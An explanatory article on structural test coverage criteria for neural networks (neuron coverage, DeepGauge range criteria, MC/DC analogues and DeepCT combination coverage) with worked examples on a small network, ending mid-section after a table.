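# Structural test coverage criteria for neural networks: neuron ranges, combinations, MC/DC-style influence and paths

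## Test adequacy in ordinary software and the parts of a neural network

A test coverage criterion, or test adequacy criterion, is a rule that lists what a set of test inputs must exercise before testing counts as thorough. In ordinary software, the list contains parts of the program, such as statements, branches or the conditions inside if-statements. Structural coverage criteria for neural networks apply the same idea to software whose behaviour comes from training. Since 2017, researchers have proposed criteria that cover single neurons, joint states of several neurons, links between a neuron and the neurons it feeds, and chains of neurons that run through several layers. Most of these proposals adapt a criterion from classical testing.

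A test suite is the set of inputs on which testers run a program or network. A coverage criterion sets a list of test requirements, such as "some test executes line 12". Coverage is the share of these requirements that the suite meets, so a suite that runs 90 of a program's 100 statements has 90% statement coverage.

### What a criterion is for

A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, too many to test, so testers need a criterion for deciding when to stop. In their survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) distinguish two uses of an adequacy criterion. As a stopping rule, it is a function that takes a program, its specification and a test suite and returns true or false. As a measurement, it takes the same three arguments and returns a number between 0 and 1. The two are easily converted into each other. For example,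 a measurement becomes a stopping rule when testers set a threshold, such as 0.8. Criteria for neural networks are usually used as measurements, since test suites rarely satisfy the more demanding ones in full.

In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a criterion that would guarantee that a program which passed an adequate test suite had no errors. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion could guarantee this, and in 1997 the exact relation between any given criterion and the reliability of the tested program was still unclear. Tests provide no evidence about a line they never run, but a line they do run may still be wrong, because coverage doesn't measure whether the output was right.

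Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide for people who check aviation software, give another reason to measure coverage. In their approach, testers write tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests ran. Code that none of these tests reaches may do something nobody asked for. They also insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing, a distinction people tend to lose when they generate inputs only to raise the coverage figure.

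### Statements, branches, paths and data flow

Four classical criteria fit on one small fragment, adapted from the same tutorial:

```
if x > 1 and y == 0:
    z = z / x
if z == 2 or y > 1:
    z = z + 1
```

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. The single test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 achieves this because both if conditions are true, and z goes from 4 to 2 to 3. The test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, which is why Hayhurst and colleagues treat statement coverage as a bare minimum.

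Branch coverage requires the tests to exercise every transfer of control, so each if condition must be true in some test and false in some test. Adding the test x = 0, y = 0, z = 0, where both conditions are false, completes branch coverage. Any suite with full branch coverage also has full statement coverage, so testers say that branch coverage subsumes statement coverage.

Path coverage requires tests to take every route from the program's entry to its exit. Two ifs in a row make four routes, and the suite so far has taken two of them. It still needs x = 2, y = 0, z = 6, where only the first if condition is true, and x = 0, y = 0, z = 2, where only the second is. Each further if can double the number of routes, and a loop can make it infinite. Dead code, which no input can reach, also prevents full statement and branch coverage. This problem is milder because testers can exclude dead code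 from the requirement, although no algorithm can decide in every case whether a line is dead. With loops, excluding unreachable paths can still leave infinitely many to test, so researchers have settled for finite selections, such as all stretches of up to n steps or all paths that visit no point twice.

Definition-use coverage, the main form of data-flow coverage, follows values through the program. A definition is a place where the program gives a variable a value, and a use is a place where it reads that value. The all-uses criterion requires that, for each definition and each use its value can reach, some test runs from one to the other without reassigning the variable on the way. The weaker all-definitions criterion requires only one use per definition. In the fragment, `z = z / x` is a definition of z and the comparison `z == 2` is one of its uses. The two tests that gave full branch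 coverage do not satisfy all-uses, because neither carries the original input value of z to `z = z + 1`. When x = 2 the division overwrites it, and when all three inputs are 0 the addition never runs. The test x = 0, y = 0, z = 2 covers this missing definition-use pair.

### Combinations of parameters

A different tradition starts from a program's inputs and settings. In t-way combinatorial testing, the tests must run through all joint values of every choice of t parameters. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, take an application that has to work on Windows or Linux, on an Intel or an AMD processor, and over the network protocol IPv4 or IPv6. That makes eight configurations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

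| Operating system | Processor | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Intel | IPv4 |
| Windows | AMD | IPv6 |
| Linux | Intel | IPv6 |
| Linux | AMD | IPv4 |

Some triples, such as Windows with Intel and IPv6, never occur in the tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of controls and settings. Twenty controls with ten settings each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, but 180 well-chosen tests cover all the pairs.

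The method relies on the empirical assumption that most faults depend on a combination of only a few parameters. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, which any complete set of two-way tests could expose. Evidence from ordinary software supports the assumption. In the web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues examined, roughly 40% of failures depended on a single parameter, another 30% on two, and almost 90% on three or fewer. They had yet to see a fault that needed seven. These findings are about programs with named parameters, and whether a network's mistakes also depend on a few neurons at a time is a separate question.

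An incomplete test suite can be scored in two ways that can give very different results. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues give an example with four on-off variables and the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The variables form six pairs with four possible joint values each, for a total of 24. The tests produce 19 of these, so total two-way coverage is 79%. But only two of the six pairs show all four joint values, so simple two-way coverage is 33%. Anyone who applies this idea to neurons has to choose between the two measures, and readers need to know which one was used to interpret the percentage.

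### MC/DC

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly tests exercise the logic within each decision. A condition is a true-or-false expression, such as a > 3, that contains no smaller one. A decision joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not". MC/DC requires the tests to invoke every entry and exit point, to make every decision and every condition both true and false, and, most importantly, to show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision.

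*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) bases its criteria on MC/DC, which it illustrates with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c is not 4). Four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC for this decision. The table gives sample values of a, b and c, but many others would work.

| Test | Sample values | a > 3 | b = 0 | c is not 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
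| 1 | a = 0, b = 0, c = 4 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | a = 5, b = 1, c = 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 together make each condition, and the whole decision, true once and false once. But code that mistakenly checked only "c is not 4" would pass both tests. Test 3 exposes the mistake because the correct decision is false there and the truncated one is true.

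Pairs of tests are used to meet the independence requirement. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and their outcomes differ, so that condition affects the outcome by itself. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c. Because the pairs share tests, three conditions need only four tests. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests, while running every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems, about four in five had a single condition, but two had between 36 and 76. At 100 tests per second, running all combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

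MC/DC needs so few tests because it leaves some combinations of conditions untested. If the programmer had written an exclusive "or" (one or the other but not both) instead of the ordinary one, all four tests in the table would still pass, because none of them makes a > 3 and b = 0 true together. Huang's lecture slides, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, list six tests for the same decision: these four, plus the cases where all three conditions are true and where all three are false. MC/DC requires neither addition, but the all-true case would catch the exclusive "or". In the combinatorial terms above, the four tests cover 9 of the 12 joint values of pairs of conditions, or 75%. This matches a result by Kuhn and colleagues, who proved that an MC/DC suite of n + 1 tests covers a share (1 + t)/2ᵗ of all t-way joint values if only one condition changes within each pair of tests used to show a condition's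 effect.

The strict form, in which every condition except the one of interest stays fixed, is called unique-cause MC/DC. A looser form, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change as long as they don't influence the outcome. Between tests 1 and 2, all three conditions change, but "(a > 3) or (b = 0)" is true both times. Only c can explain why the decision flips, so under masking MC/DC this pair is good evidence that c affects the decision. The difference between the two forms matters more in a neural network than in a three-condition decision, because changing a network's input tends to change the values of a great many neurons at once.

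MC/DC owes its standing to aviation. The standards body RTCA published the guidance document DO-178B in 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in 2011. Both grade airborne software by how serious its failure would be, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, DO-178B calls for statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage (every decision comes out both true and false) at levels A and B, and MC/DC at level A only. DO-178C keeps the MC/DC requirement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves airborne software in the United States, accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, though others may be possible. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) says that applicants who use DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. NASA also requires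 100% MC/DC for safety-critical software in its own projects, with a formal waiver for anything less. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, cites an industry survey in which many respondents called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function built from many small, nearly identical units called neurons, which stand in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, for instance the pixels of an image. Each neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the products together with one more number, its bias:

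u = bias + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … 

It then passes the sum u through an activation function and sends the result on. The most common activation function in the networks that coverage researchers first studied is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: v = max(u, 0). A neuron is active for an input if u is above a threshold, which is zero unless stated otherwise. With ReLU, an inactive neuron sends zero and so contributes nothing to the next layer. Layers between input and output are hidden layers. In a network that classifies images, the last layer has one neuron per label, and the label with the largest value is the network's answer.

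Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, but a training procedure adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the network's answers on labelled examples are mostly right. In *DeepXplore*, the paper that introduced neuron coverage, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) stress that even a network's developers mostly do not know the rules it has learned.

Neural networks also usually lack a specification to test against, since nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a cat. Researchers often rely instead on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to see the difference but which the network gets wrong. Sun and colleagues give a definition that can be checked automatically, in which two inputs form an adversarial example if they lie within a chosen distance of each other, the network labels them differently, and one of them belongs to the training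 or validation data. Much of the experimental work on coverage uses such examples in place of bugs.

### A small network to compute with

Sun and colleagues explain their criteria on a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of three neurons each and an output layer that plays no part in the calculations. All biases are zero. The weights are

W1 = [4 0 −1; 1 −2 1] and W2 = [2 3 −1; −7 6 4; 1 −5 9],

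where semicolons separate rows, each row belongs to a sending neuron and each column to a receiving one. Call the neurons of the first hidden layer A1, A2 and A3 and those of the second B1, B2 and B3. Written out, their values before ReLU are

```
A1 = 4·x1 + x2          B1 =  2·a1 − 7·a2 +   a3
A2 =      − 2·x2        B2 =  3·a1 + 6·a2 − 5·a3
A3 =  −x1 + x2          B3 =   −a1 + 4·a2 + 9·a3
```

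with a1, a2 and a3 standing for the outputs of A1, A2 and A3 after ReLU.

For the input P = (0.1, −0.01), A1 gets 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39, A2 gets 0.02, and A3 gets −0.1 − 0.01 = −0.11. ReLU turns A3's value into 0, so B1 gets 2 × 0.39 − 7 × 0.02 = 0.64. The same steps give the remaining entries for P and for two more inputs, Q = (0, −1) and R = (0, 1). All entries are values before ReLU, so a positive entry means the neuron is active.

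| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.1, −0.01) | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.64 | 1.29 | −0.31 |
| Q = (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| R = (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |

Q and R come from Sun and colleagues. P is their input (0.1, 0), changed slightly so that A2 is not exactly zero. They count a neuron at zero as active, but it is inactive if its value must exceed the threshold, so whether A2 changes state between (0.1, 0) and Q depends on the convention.

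### Why code coverage says almost nothing about a network

A network is software, so a tester could simply measure the coverage of its code. The code for one neuron, following Huang, is short:

```
u = bias
for each incoming connection:
    u = u + weight * value
v = 0
if u > 0:
    v = u
```

The program runs these same lines for every neuron. On input P, A1 is positive, so the last line runs, and A3 is negative, so the program skips it. The first hidden layer on this one input is therefore enough for full statement coverage and full branch coverage. It is also enough for full MC/DC, which aviation requires only for its most critical software, because every decision in this code has a single condition, and MC/DC then requires only that the condition be true at least once and false at least once.

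If a network's trained weights were replaced with random numbers, its answers would be ruined, but its code would be unchanged and nearly any input would still achieve 100% code coverage. In an ordinary program, a rare behaviour generally has its own lines of code. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only for one particular input value. If no test uses that value, a coverage report shows the faulty branch as code that never ran. In a network, a rare behaviour might instead require a neuron that responds to noses and a neuron that responds to red to be strongly active together, as for a photograph of a clown. That behaviour has no line of code of its own because it is encoded in the weights, like everything else the network has learned.

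Pei and colleagues also ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, for tasks that included recognising handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% for every network. Over the same inputs, the share of neurons whose output exceeded 0.75 (after rescaling where layers had different ranges) was between 0.3% and 33.1%. These results are enough to reject code coverage, which was the same for every test suite, but they are much weaker evidence for counting neurons. The low percentages depend on a high threshold, and a measure can vary between suites without tracking anything a tester cares about.

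Path coverage is the only classical control-flow criterion that would distinguish between inputs, because each neuron's if-statement can go either way and each combination of outcomes is a separate path through the code. But even the small network's six hidden neurons allow up to 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and Huang puts the figure for realistic networks above 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Researchers therefore looked for units in the network itself, rather than in its code, that could replace statements, conditions and paths.

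| In an ordinary program | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Statement | Neuron |
| Parameter with a few possible values | Neuron in a layer, with its output sorted into a few states |
| Condition in a decision | Neuron in the layer before (condition neuron) |
| Decision | Neuron in the next layer that it feeds (decision neuron) |
| Execution path | Chain of neurons across several layers |

These matches are approximate. A statement either runs or does not, but every neuron computes a value on every input, so someone has to decide which values count as exercising it. A condition can only change between true and false, whereas a neuron's value can change sign, as A1's does from P to Q (0.39 to −1), or change size but keep its sign, as B2's does from Q to P (12 to 1.29). Sun and colleagues therefore need separate definitions for the two kinds of change.

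The analogy is loosest for paths. In the table, a path is a chain of neurons such as A1 to B3, and the small network has nine of these between its hidden layers. Huang instead matches an execution path with the complete pattern of active and inactive neurons that an input produces. This is closer to how the code runs, but the number of possible patterns again grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

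## Coverage of the output range of single neurons

Output-range criteria measure which values each neuron has taken during testing, treating each neuron separately. They are the oldest coverage criteria for neural networks and remain among the most common. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers and classed a third of the criteria based on the internals of feedforward networks (in which signals run only from input to output) as criteria for single neurons. Most single-neuron criteria divide a neuron's continuous output into a few ranges and differ mainly in where they set the boundaries.

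### Neuron coverage

The neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues makes a single cut, at a threshold t. A neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds t for at least one input in the test suite T:

```
NC(T) = (neurons with output > t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)
```

The paper's formula has "for all inputs" where it should have "for at least one input", as the text makes clear. If someone implemented the formula as printed, adding tests could lower coverage.

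In the small network from the previous section, with t = 0, input Q activates A2, B2 and B3, and input R activates A1, A3, B1 and B3. Together they cover all six neurons, so no further test can raise the coverage. (Under the "for all" reading they would cover one of six, since only B3 is active for both.) The same can happen in a trained network. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with two inputs at threshold zero. Most inputs activated all of its neurons. They then found many more inputs that the network got wrong.

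A higher threshold makes the criterion harder to satisfy. On input P, the six neurons output 0.39, 0.02, 0, 0.64, 1.29 and 0. P alone therefore covers four neurons at t = 0, three at t = 0.2, two at t = 0.5 and only B2 at t = 0.75. Q and R together still cover all six at t = 0.75, but only three at t = 2.

When layers work on very different scales, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer's outputs. For each input, they subtract the layer's smallest output and divide by the difference between its largest and smallest. As a result, a neuron can count as active on one input and inactive on another where its actual output is larger. On P, the second hidden layer outputs 0.64, 1.29 and 0, so B1's rescaled value is 0.64/1.29, or about 0.50. On R, the layer outputs 3, 0 and 8, so B1's rescaled value is 3/8, or about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.4, B1 is active on P and inactive on R, although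 its actual output on R is almost five times as large.

Pei and colleagues chose neurons as the unit because each neuron tends to respond to a different feature. To support this, they ran 200 pairs of handwritten digits through LeNet-5, a larger relative of LeNet-1 with 268 neurons. An image activated about 84 of them. Two images shared 74 active neurons on average if they had the same label and 46 if they had different labels, so the set of active neurons depends on what an image shows. But neuron coverage keeps only the union of these sets over the whole suite, and the union can include nearly every neuron long before the tests are very varied.

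### Ranges taken from the training data

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected to using one threshold for every neuron. They found that some neurons have a high average output that hardly varies, while others have a low average and vary a lot. A neuron whose outputs all lie near 0.1 never exceeds a threshold of 0.75, and one whose outputs all lie near 5 exceeds it on every input.

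Ma and colleagues give each neuron its own range. After training, the tester runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's smallest and largest outputs, called low and high. The interval from low to high is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it is the corner-case region. Ma and colleagues would have preferred to use each neuron's full distribution of outputs, but they thought this would take too many resources for large networks, whereas two numbers per neuron take little storage.

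Three criteria use these bounds. (*DeepGauge* also introduced top-k criteria, which rank the neurons within a layer.) **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests have reached. **Neuron boundary coverage** counts the corner-case regions they have reached, two per neuron. **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the upper ones. With N neurons, of which U have exceeded their high bound for some test and L have fallen below their low bound for some test:

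```
KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × N)
NBC(T)     = (U + L) / (2 × N)
SNAC(T)    = U / N
```

This example uses only the second hidden layer of the small network. The network has no training data, so the bounds are invented.

| Neuron | Output on P | Output on Q | Output on R | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.64 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B2 | 1.29 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
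| B3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

With k = 2, B1 has the sections 0 to 2 and 2 to 4. P and Q fall into the lower section and R into the upper, so the tests cover both. The tests also cover both sections of B3. For B2, P and R fall into the lower section, while Q's output of 12 is out of range and counts for neither. The tests therefore cover 5 of 6 sections, or 83%. For the same three inputs, coverage is 100% with k = 1, 33% with k = 5, 23% with k = 10 and 2.3% with k = 100.

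One input can reach at most one section per neuron, so m inputs can cover at most m/k of the sections. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single inputs therefore have the same k-multisection coverage. This makes the measure usable for comparing whole suites but of little use for choosing the most valuable single test. In the example, P and R reach three sections each, while Q reaches only two because it drives B2 out of its range.

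Q counts towards the boundary criteria because it covers one of the three upper corner-case regions. This gives a strong neuron activation coverage of 33% and, with one of six corner-case regions covered in total, a neuron boundary coverage of 17%. No input can reach the three lower regions, because ReLU never outputs less than zero. Any ReLU neuron that was inactive for some training input has a low bound of zero and therefore an empty lower region, so neuron boundary coverage can have a ceiling near 50%.

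### How much the threshold and k change the figure

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the coverage of the standard test sets of several networks at different settings. The table gives some of their results in percent. ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line.

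| Network | NC, t = 0 | NC, t = 0.2 | NC, t = 0.5 | NC, t = 0.75 | KMNC, k = 10 | KMNC, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100 | 61.9 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 95.0 | 60.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1 | 85.7 | 74.0 | 67.1 | 90.7 | 59.1 |
| ResNet20 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 14.0 | 98.8 | 71.2 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 67.7 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 52.9 | 62.4 | 43.5 |

The ranking of the networks by neuron coverage also depends on the threshold. ResNet20 has the highest coverage in the table at a threshold of 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. A statement like "this test set achieves 99% neuron coverage" therefore means little without the threshold, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, also found most existing criteria highly sensitive to such settings, and complained that the papers proposing these criteria hardly explain how to choose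 the values.

The choice of k is a little easier to reason about, because a larger k requires a finer spread of values. But coverage mostly reflects the size of the suite when k is far above the number of tests, and it approaches 100% for almost any suite when k is very small. On LeNet-5, a tenth of the test set reached the maximum neuron coverage, whereas k-multisection and boundary coverage rose more gradually as Usman and colleagues added tests. They took this as a sign that the range-based criteria may be more informative about a test set's quality. The result does show that coverage under these criteria still rises with new inputs, but a count of distinct images would also rise.

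### What the criteria leave out

All four criteria measure each neuron separately. Q and R give the small network full neuron coverage, but neither input activates A1 and A2 together, as P does. In the clown example, an ordinary face could cover the nose neuron and a red car the red neuron, and the tester would not see that the combination was untested. Increasing k doesn't help, since it only divides each neuron's range more finely.

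Yuan and colleagues make the same objection geometrically. They plotted the outputs of two neurons against each other and found that images of different digits formed clouds of different shapes. Rotating such a cloud by 90 degrees would mean the network was treating those images quite differently, yet the single-neuron criteria might hardly change. Their alternative measures how the outputs within a layer vary together. However, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this measure is not monotonic (extra tests can lower the score) and that it depends on the order of the tests. The criteria in this section have neither problem.

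The criteria also ignore how often a value occurs, so one input in a section counts as much as a thousand. Usman and colleagues built a tool that reports how many inputs cover each item, reasoning that almost every test runs almost every neuron and that running a neuron a few times may not expose its different behaviours. The k-multisection criterion gives a section that holds half the training data the same weight as one that holds a single odd image. Such an image can also extend the neuron's range and so widen every section. If one training input had driven B1 to 40 instead of 4, each of its five sections would be 8 wide, and P, Q and R would all fall into the first.

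*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) addresses this weakness by estimating how densely ordinary data cover each possible state of a neuron, instead of recording only the two extremes. A value can then count as rare even if it lies well inside the range. The method is mainly used to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which is somewhat different from deciding whether testing has been thorough.

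Finally, a neuron can count as covered without noticeably affecting the network's answer, for instance because its outgoing weights are tiny. Conversely, a neuron that counts as inactive can still affect later neurons. On P, A1 outputs 0.39, so it is inactive at a threshold of 0.5. But it contributes 2 × 0.39 = 0.78 to B1, which has a value of 0.64 and would be at −0.14, and so inactive, without A1. An inactive ReLU neuron is certain to output zero only if the threshold is zero, and Yuan and colleagues note that in general an "unactivated" neuron can still affect the prediction.

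Two later variants try to focus on the most important neurons. CriticalFuzz, as Guo and colleagues describe it, covers only critical neurons, defined as those with high outputs for a large part of the training data. However, a neuron with a high output may have little influence on the network's answer. *Themis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures sensitivity instead. It adds noise such as simulated raindrops to an input and records how much each neuron's output changes, on the theory that large changes tend to alter the answer. Its coverage is the share of neurons for which it has collected enough of these changes to estimate their distribution reliably. This removes the hand-set activation threshold, but the percentage now measures how complete a statistical sample is, and it relies on the assumption that the changes follow a normal distribution.

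### Why unusual inputs raise boundary coverage

The training data score zero on both boundary criteria by construction, and inputs that closely resemble them will score little more. Raising the score requires inputs that push neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. The criteria don't measure whether the network handles those inputs correctly.

Scaling up an input to the small network can cover corner-case regions without changing the label. The network's biases are all zero, so multiplying an input by ten multiplies every neuron's output by ten. The input (0, 10), which is ten times R, gives B1 an output of 30 and B3 an output of 80, far above the invented bounds of 4 and 9. It therefore covers two of the layer's three upper corner-case regions, and Q covers the third. If the output layer has no biases either, all the label scores also grow tenfold and stay in the same order, so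 the network gives (0, 10) the same label as R.

There is still a reasonable case for testing such inputs, because training never corrected the network's behaviour on them, and Ma and colleagues argue that defects can exist in corner-case regions as well as in the major function region. But many inputs in those regions may be ones the network will never need to handle. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used models of the training data to classify generated tests as valid or invalid. Across eight networks, three test generators and four criteria (neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage), the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. In a quarter of cases, they raised total coverage by more than 10%. A tester therefore can't tell from a rise in coverage alone whether the new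 tests are valid.

### The DeepGauge experiments

In 2018, Ma and colleagues tested their criteria on five image classifiers. Three were LeNet networks with 52, 148 and 268 neurons, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The other two, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, had about 16,000 and 94,000 neurons and classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For these two networks, they used a sample of 5,000 test images.

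They then generated adversarial examples with four known attacks, added one attack's output at a time to the ordinary test images, and measured coverage again. One attack could not run on the two large networks. The table shows percent coverage for the ordinary tests and, after the arrow, the highest coverage with any one attack's images added.

| Network | KMNC, k = 1,000 | KMNC, k = 10,000 | NBC | SNAC |
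|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 64.5 → 77.7 | 37.3 → 51.5 | 43.3 → 49.0 | 38.5 → 46.2 |
| LeNet-4 | 70.4 → 77.7 | 39.7 → 52.3 | 9.1 → 16.2 | 13.5 → 27.7 |
| LeNet-5 | 68.5 → 73.8 | 37.2 → 48.8 | 8.6 → 13.4 | 14.9 → 23.5 |
| VGG-19 | 32.2 → 38.0 | 13.5 → 19.1 | 2.8 → 8.7 | 4.6 → 10.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 → 47.8 | 22.8 → 29.6 | 4.1 → 11.5 | 4.7 → 13.1 |

Ordinary tests mostly kept neuron outputs within the training range, though less so on LeNet-1. Outputs outside that range were often only slightly outside it. When Ma and colleagues raised LeNet-4's upper bounds by half a standard deviation of each neuron's output, strong activation coverage fell from 13.5% to 1.4%. Size alone did not make a network harder to cover, since ResNet-50 had higher coverage than the much smaller VGG-19.

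Ma and colleagues measured neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 and found it almost the same with and without adversarial examples. They concluded that neuron coverage could hardly distinguish inputs the network gets right from inputs it gets wrong, whereas their own criteria could. They suggested that higher coverage might mean a better chance of finding defects, but acknowledged that an increase doesn't guarantee finding new ones.

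The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Each set of adversarial examples was as large as the original test set, so adding it doubled the number of tests, and adding tests can never lower coverage under these criteria. Doubling the tests can raise k-multisection coverage substantially, even with no adversarial examples. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly and at random over 10,000 sections, 10,000 tests would reach about 63% of them and 20,000 tests about 86%. On ImageNet, the 5,000 ordinary images could cover at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections. The comparison needed a control that added the same number of correctly classified images instead, but *DeepGauge* reports none.

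The boundary results are harder to attribute to test suite size alone, because ResNet-50's strong activation coverage nearly tripled under one attack. But the results varied greatly with the kind of attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes that fool the network, left strong activation coverage unchanged at 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5. Adding thousands of adversarial examples to a suite therefore may not push any more neurons above their training ranges.

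Coverage figures don't carry over well between studies. For LeNet-4 on the MNIST test set, Usman and colleagues measured a neuron boundary coverage of 0.66%, while *DeepGauge* reported 9.1%. For LeNet-1, the two results were 0.87% and 43.3%. These gaps could come from differences in the trained weights or in which layers each tool counts. Given such gaps, it is unwise to apply a target percentage from one study to another network.

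## Coverage of combinations of neuron outputs within a layer

Combination criteria measure which joint states of several neurons have occurred during testing. Output-range criteria do not measure this. For example, the inputs Q and R fully cover the small network under those criteria, even though neither input makes A1 and A2 active together. Most combination criteria stay within one layer. Neurons in the same layer do not take input from each other, but together they determine the values in the next layer.

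### Whether a few neurons are enough

T-way testing is used in ordinary software because most faults depend on only a few parameters. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites this finding as a reason to apply the method to neurons. But its experiments tested only pairs of neurons, so they can't show whether larger combinations would have exposed more, and the paper leaves the effect of t as an open question.

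The premise may not carry over, because a neuron adds up contributions from the whole layer before it, and two of those contributions rarely determine its value. Recording only whether neurons are active also discards how strongly they are active. In the small network, a new input S = (0.1, −0.2) differs from P only in x₂. On both inputs, A1 and A2 are active and A3 is not. But A2's output rises from 0.02 on P to 0.4 on S, and B1 falls from 0.64 to 2 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.4 = −2.4. Even the states of all three first-layer neurons don't determine whether B1 is active, so testing one input that produces a joint state gives little evidence about other inputs that produce the same state.

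*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) raises two further difficulties. The outputs of many learned models vary randomly, so testing each combination once may be inadequate. This matters little for an image classifier with fixed weights, which normally gives the same answer for the same input. The inputs a model meets in operation may also differ from those in training and testing, which is a concern for almost any network. For neurons, the few-parameters premise is an analogy that nobody in this line of work has tested directly.

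### Dense and sparse coverage

The later version of the proposal, by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, in *DeepCT*, appeared in 2019. It gives each neuron two states, active if its output is above zero and inactive otherwise. A t-way combination is a choice of t neurons from one layer, and it has 2ᵗ joint states. Three measures follow:

```
dense(t)     = (joint states covered, over all t-way combinations)
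               / (2^t × number of t-way combinations)

sparse(t)    = (t-way combinations with all 2^t states covered)
               / (number of t-way combinations)

complete(p,t) = (t-way combinations with at least a share p of states covered)
               / (number of t-way combinations)
```

Dense coverage applies the total t-way coverage of Kuhn and colleagues to neurons, and sparse coverage applies their simple t-way coverage. Sparse coverage is also (p, t)-completeness with p = 1.

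*DeepCT* illustrates the measures with a layer of four neurons and four tests, where 1 stands for active:

| Test | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four neurons form six pairs with four joint states each, or 24 in total. In these tests n1 always has the same state as n3, and n2 the same state as n4, so each of those two pairs takes only two of its four joint states. The other four pairs take all four. Dense coverage is therefore 20/24, or 83.3%, and sparse coverage is 4/6, or 66.7%. Every pair takes at least half its joint states, so (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100%.

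The small network has three pairs in each hidden layer, which again makes six pairs and 24 states. The table lists the joint states that P, Q and R produce.

| Pair | P | Q | R | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 3 of 4 |
| A1, A3 | 10 | 00 | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| A2, A3 | 10 | 10 | 01 | 2 of 4 |
| B1, B2 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 3 of 4 |
| B1, B3 | 10 | 01 | 11 | 3 of 4 |
| B2, B3 | 10 | 11 | 01 | 3 of 4 |

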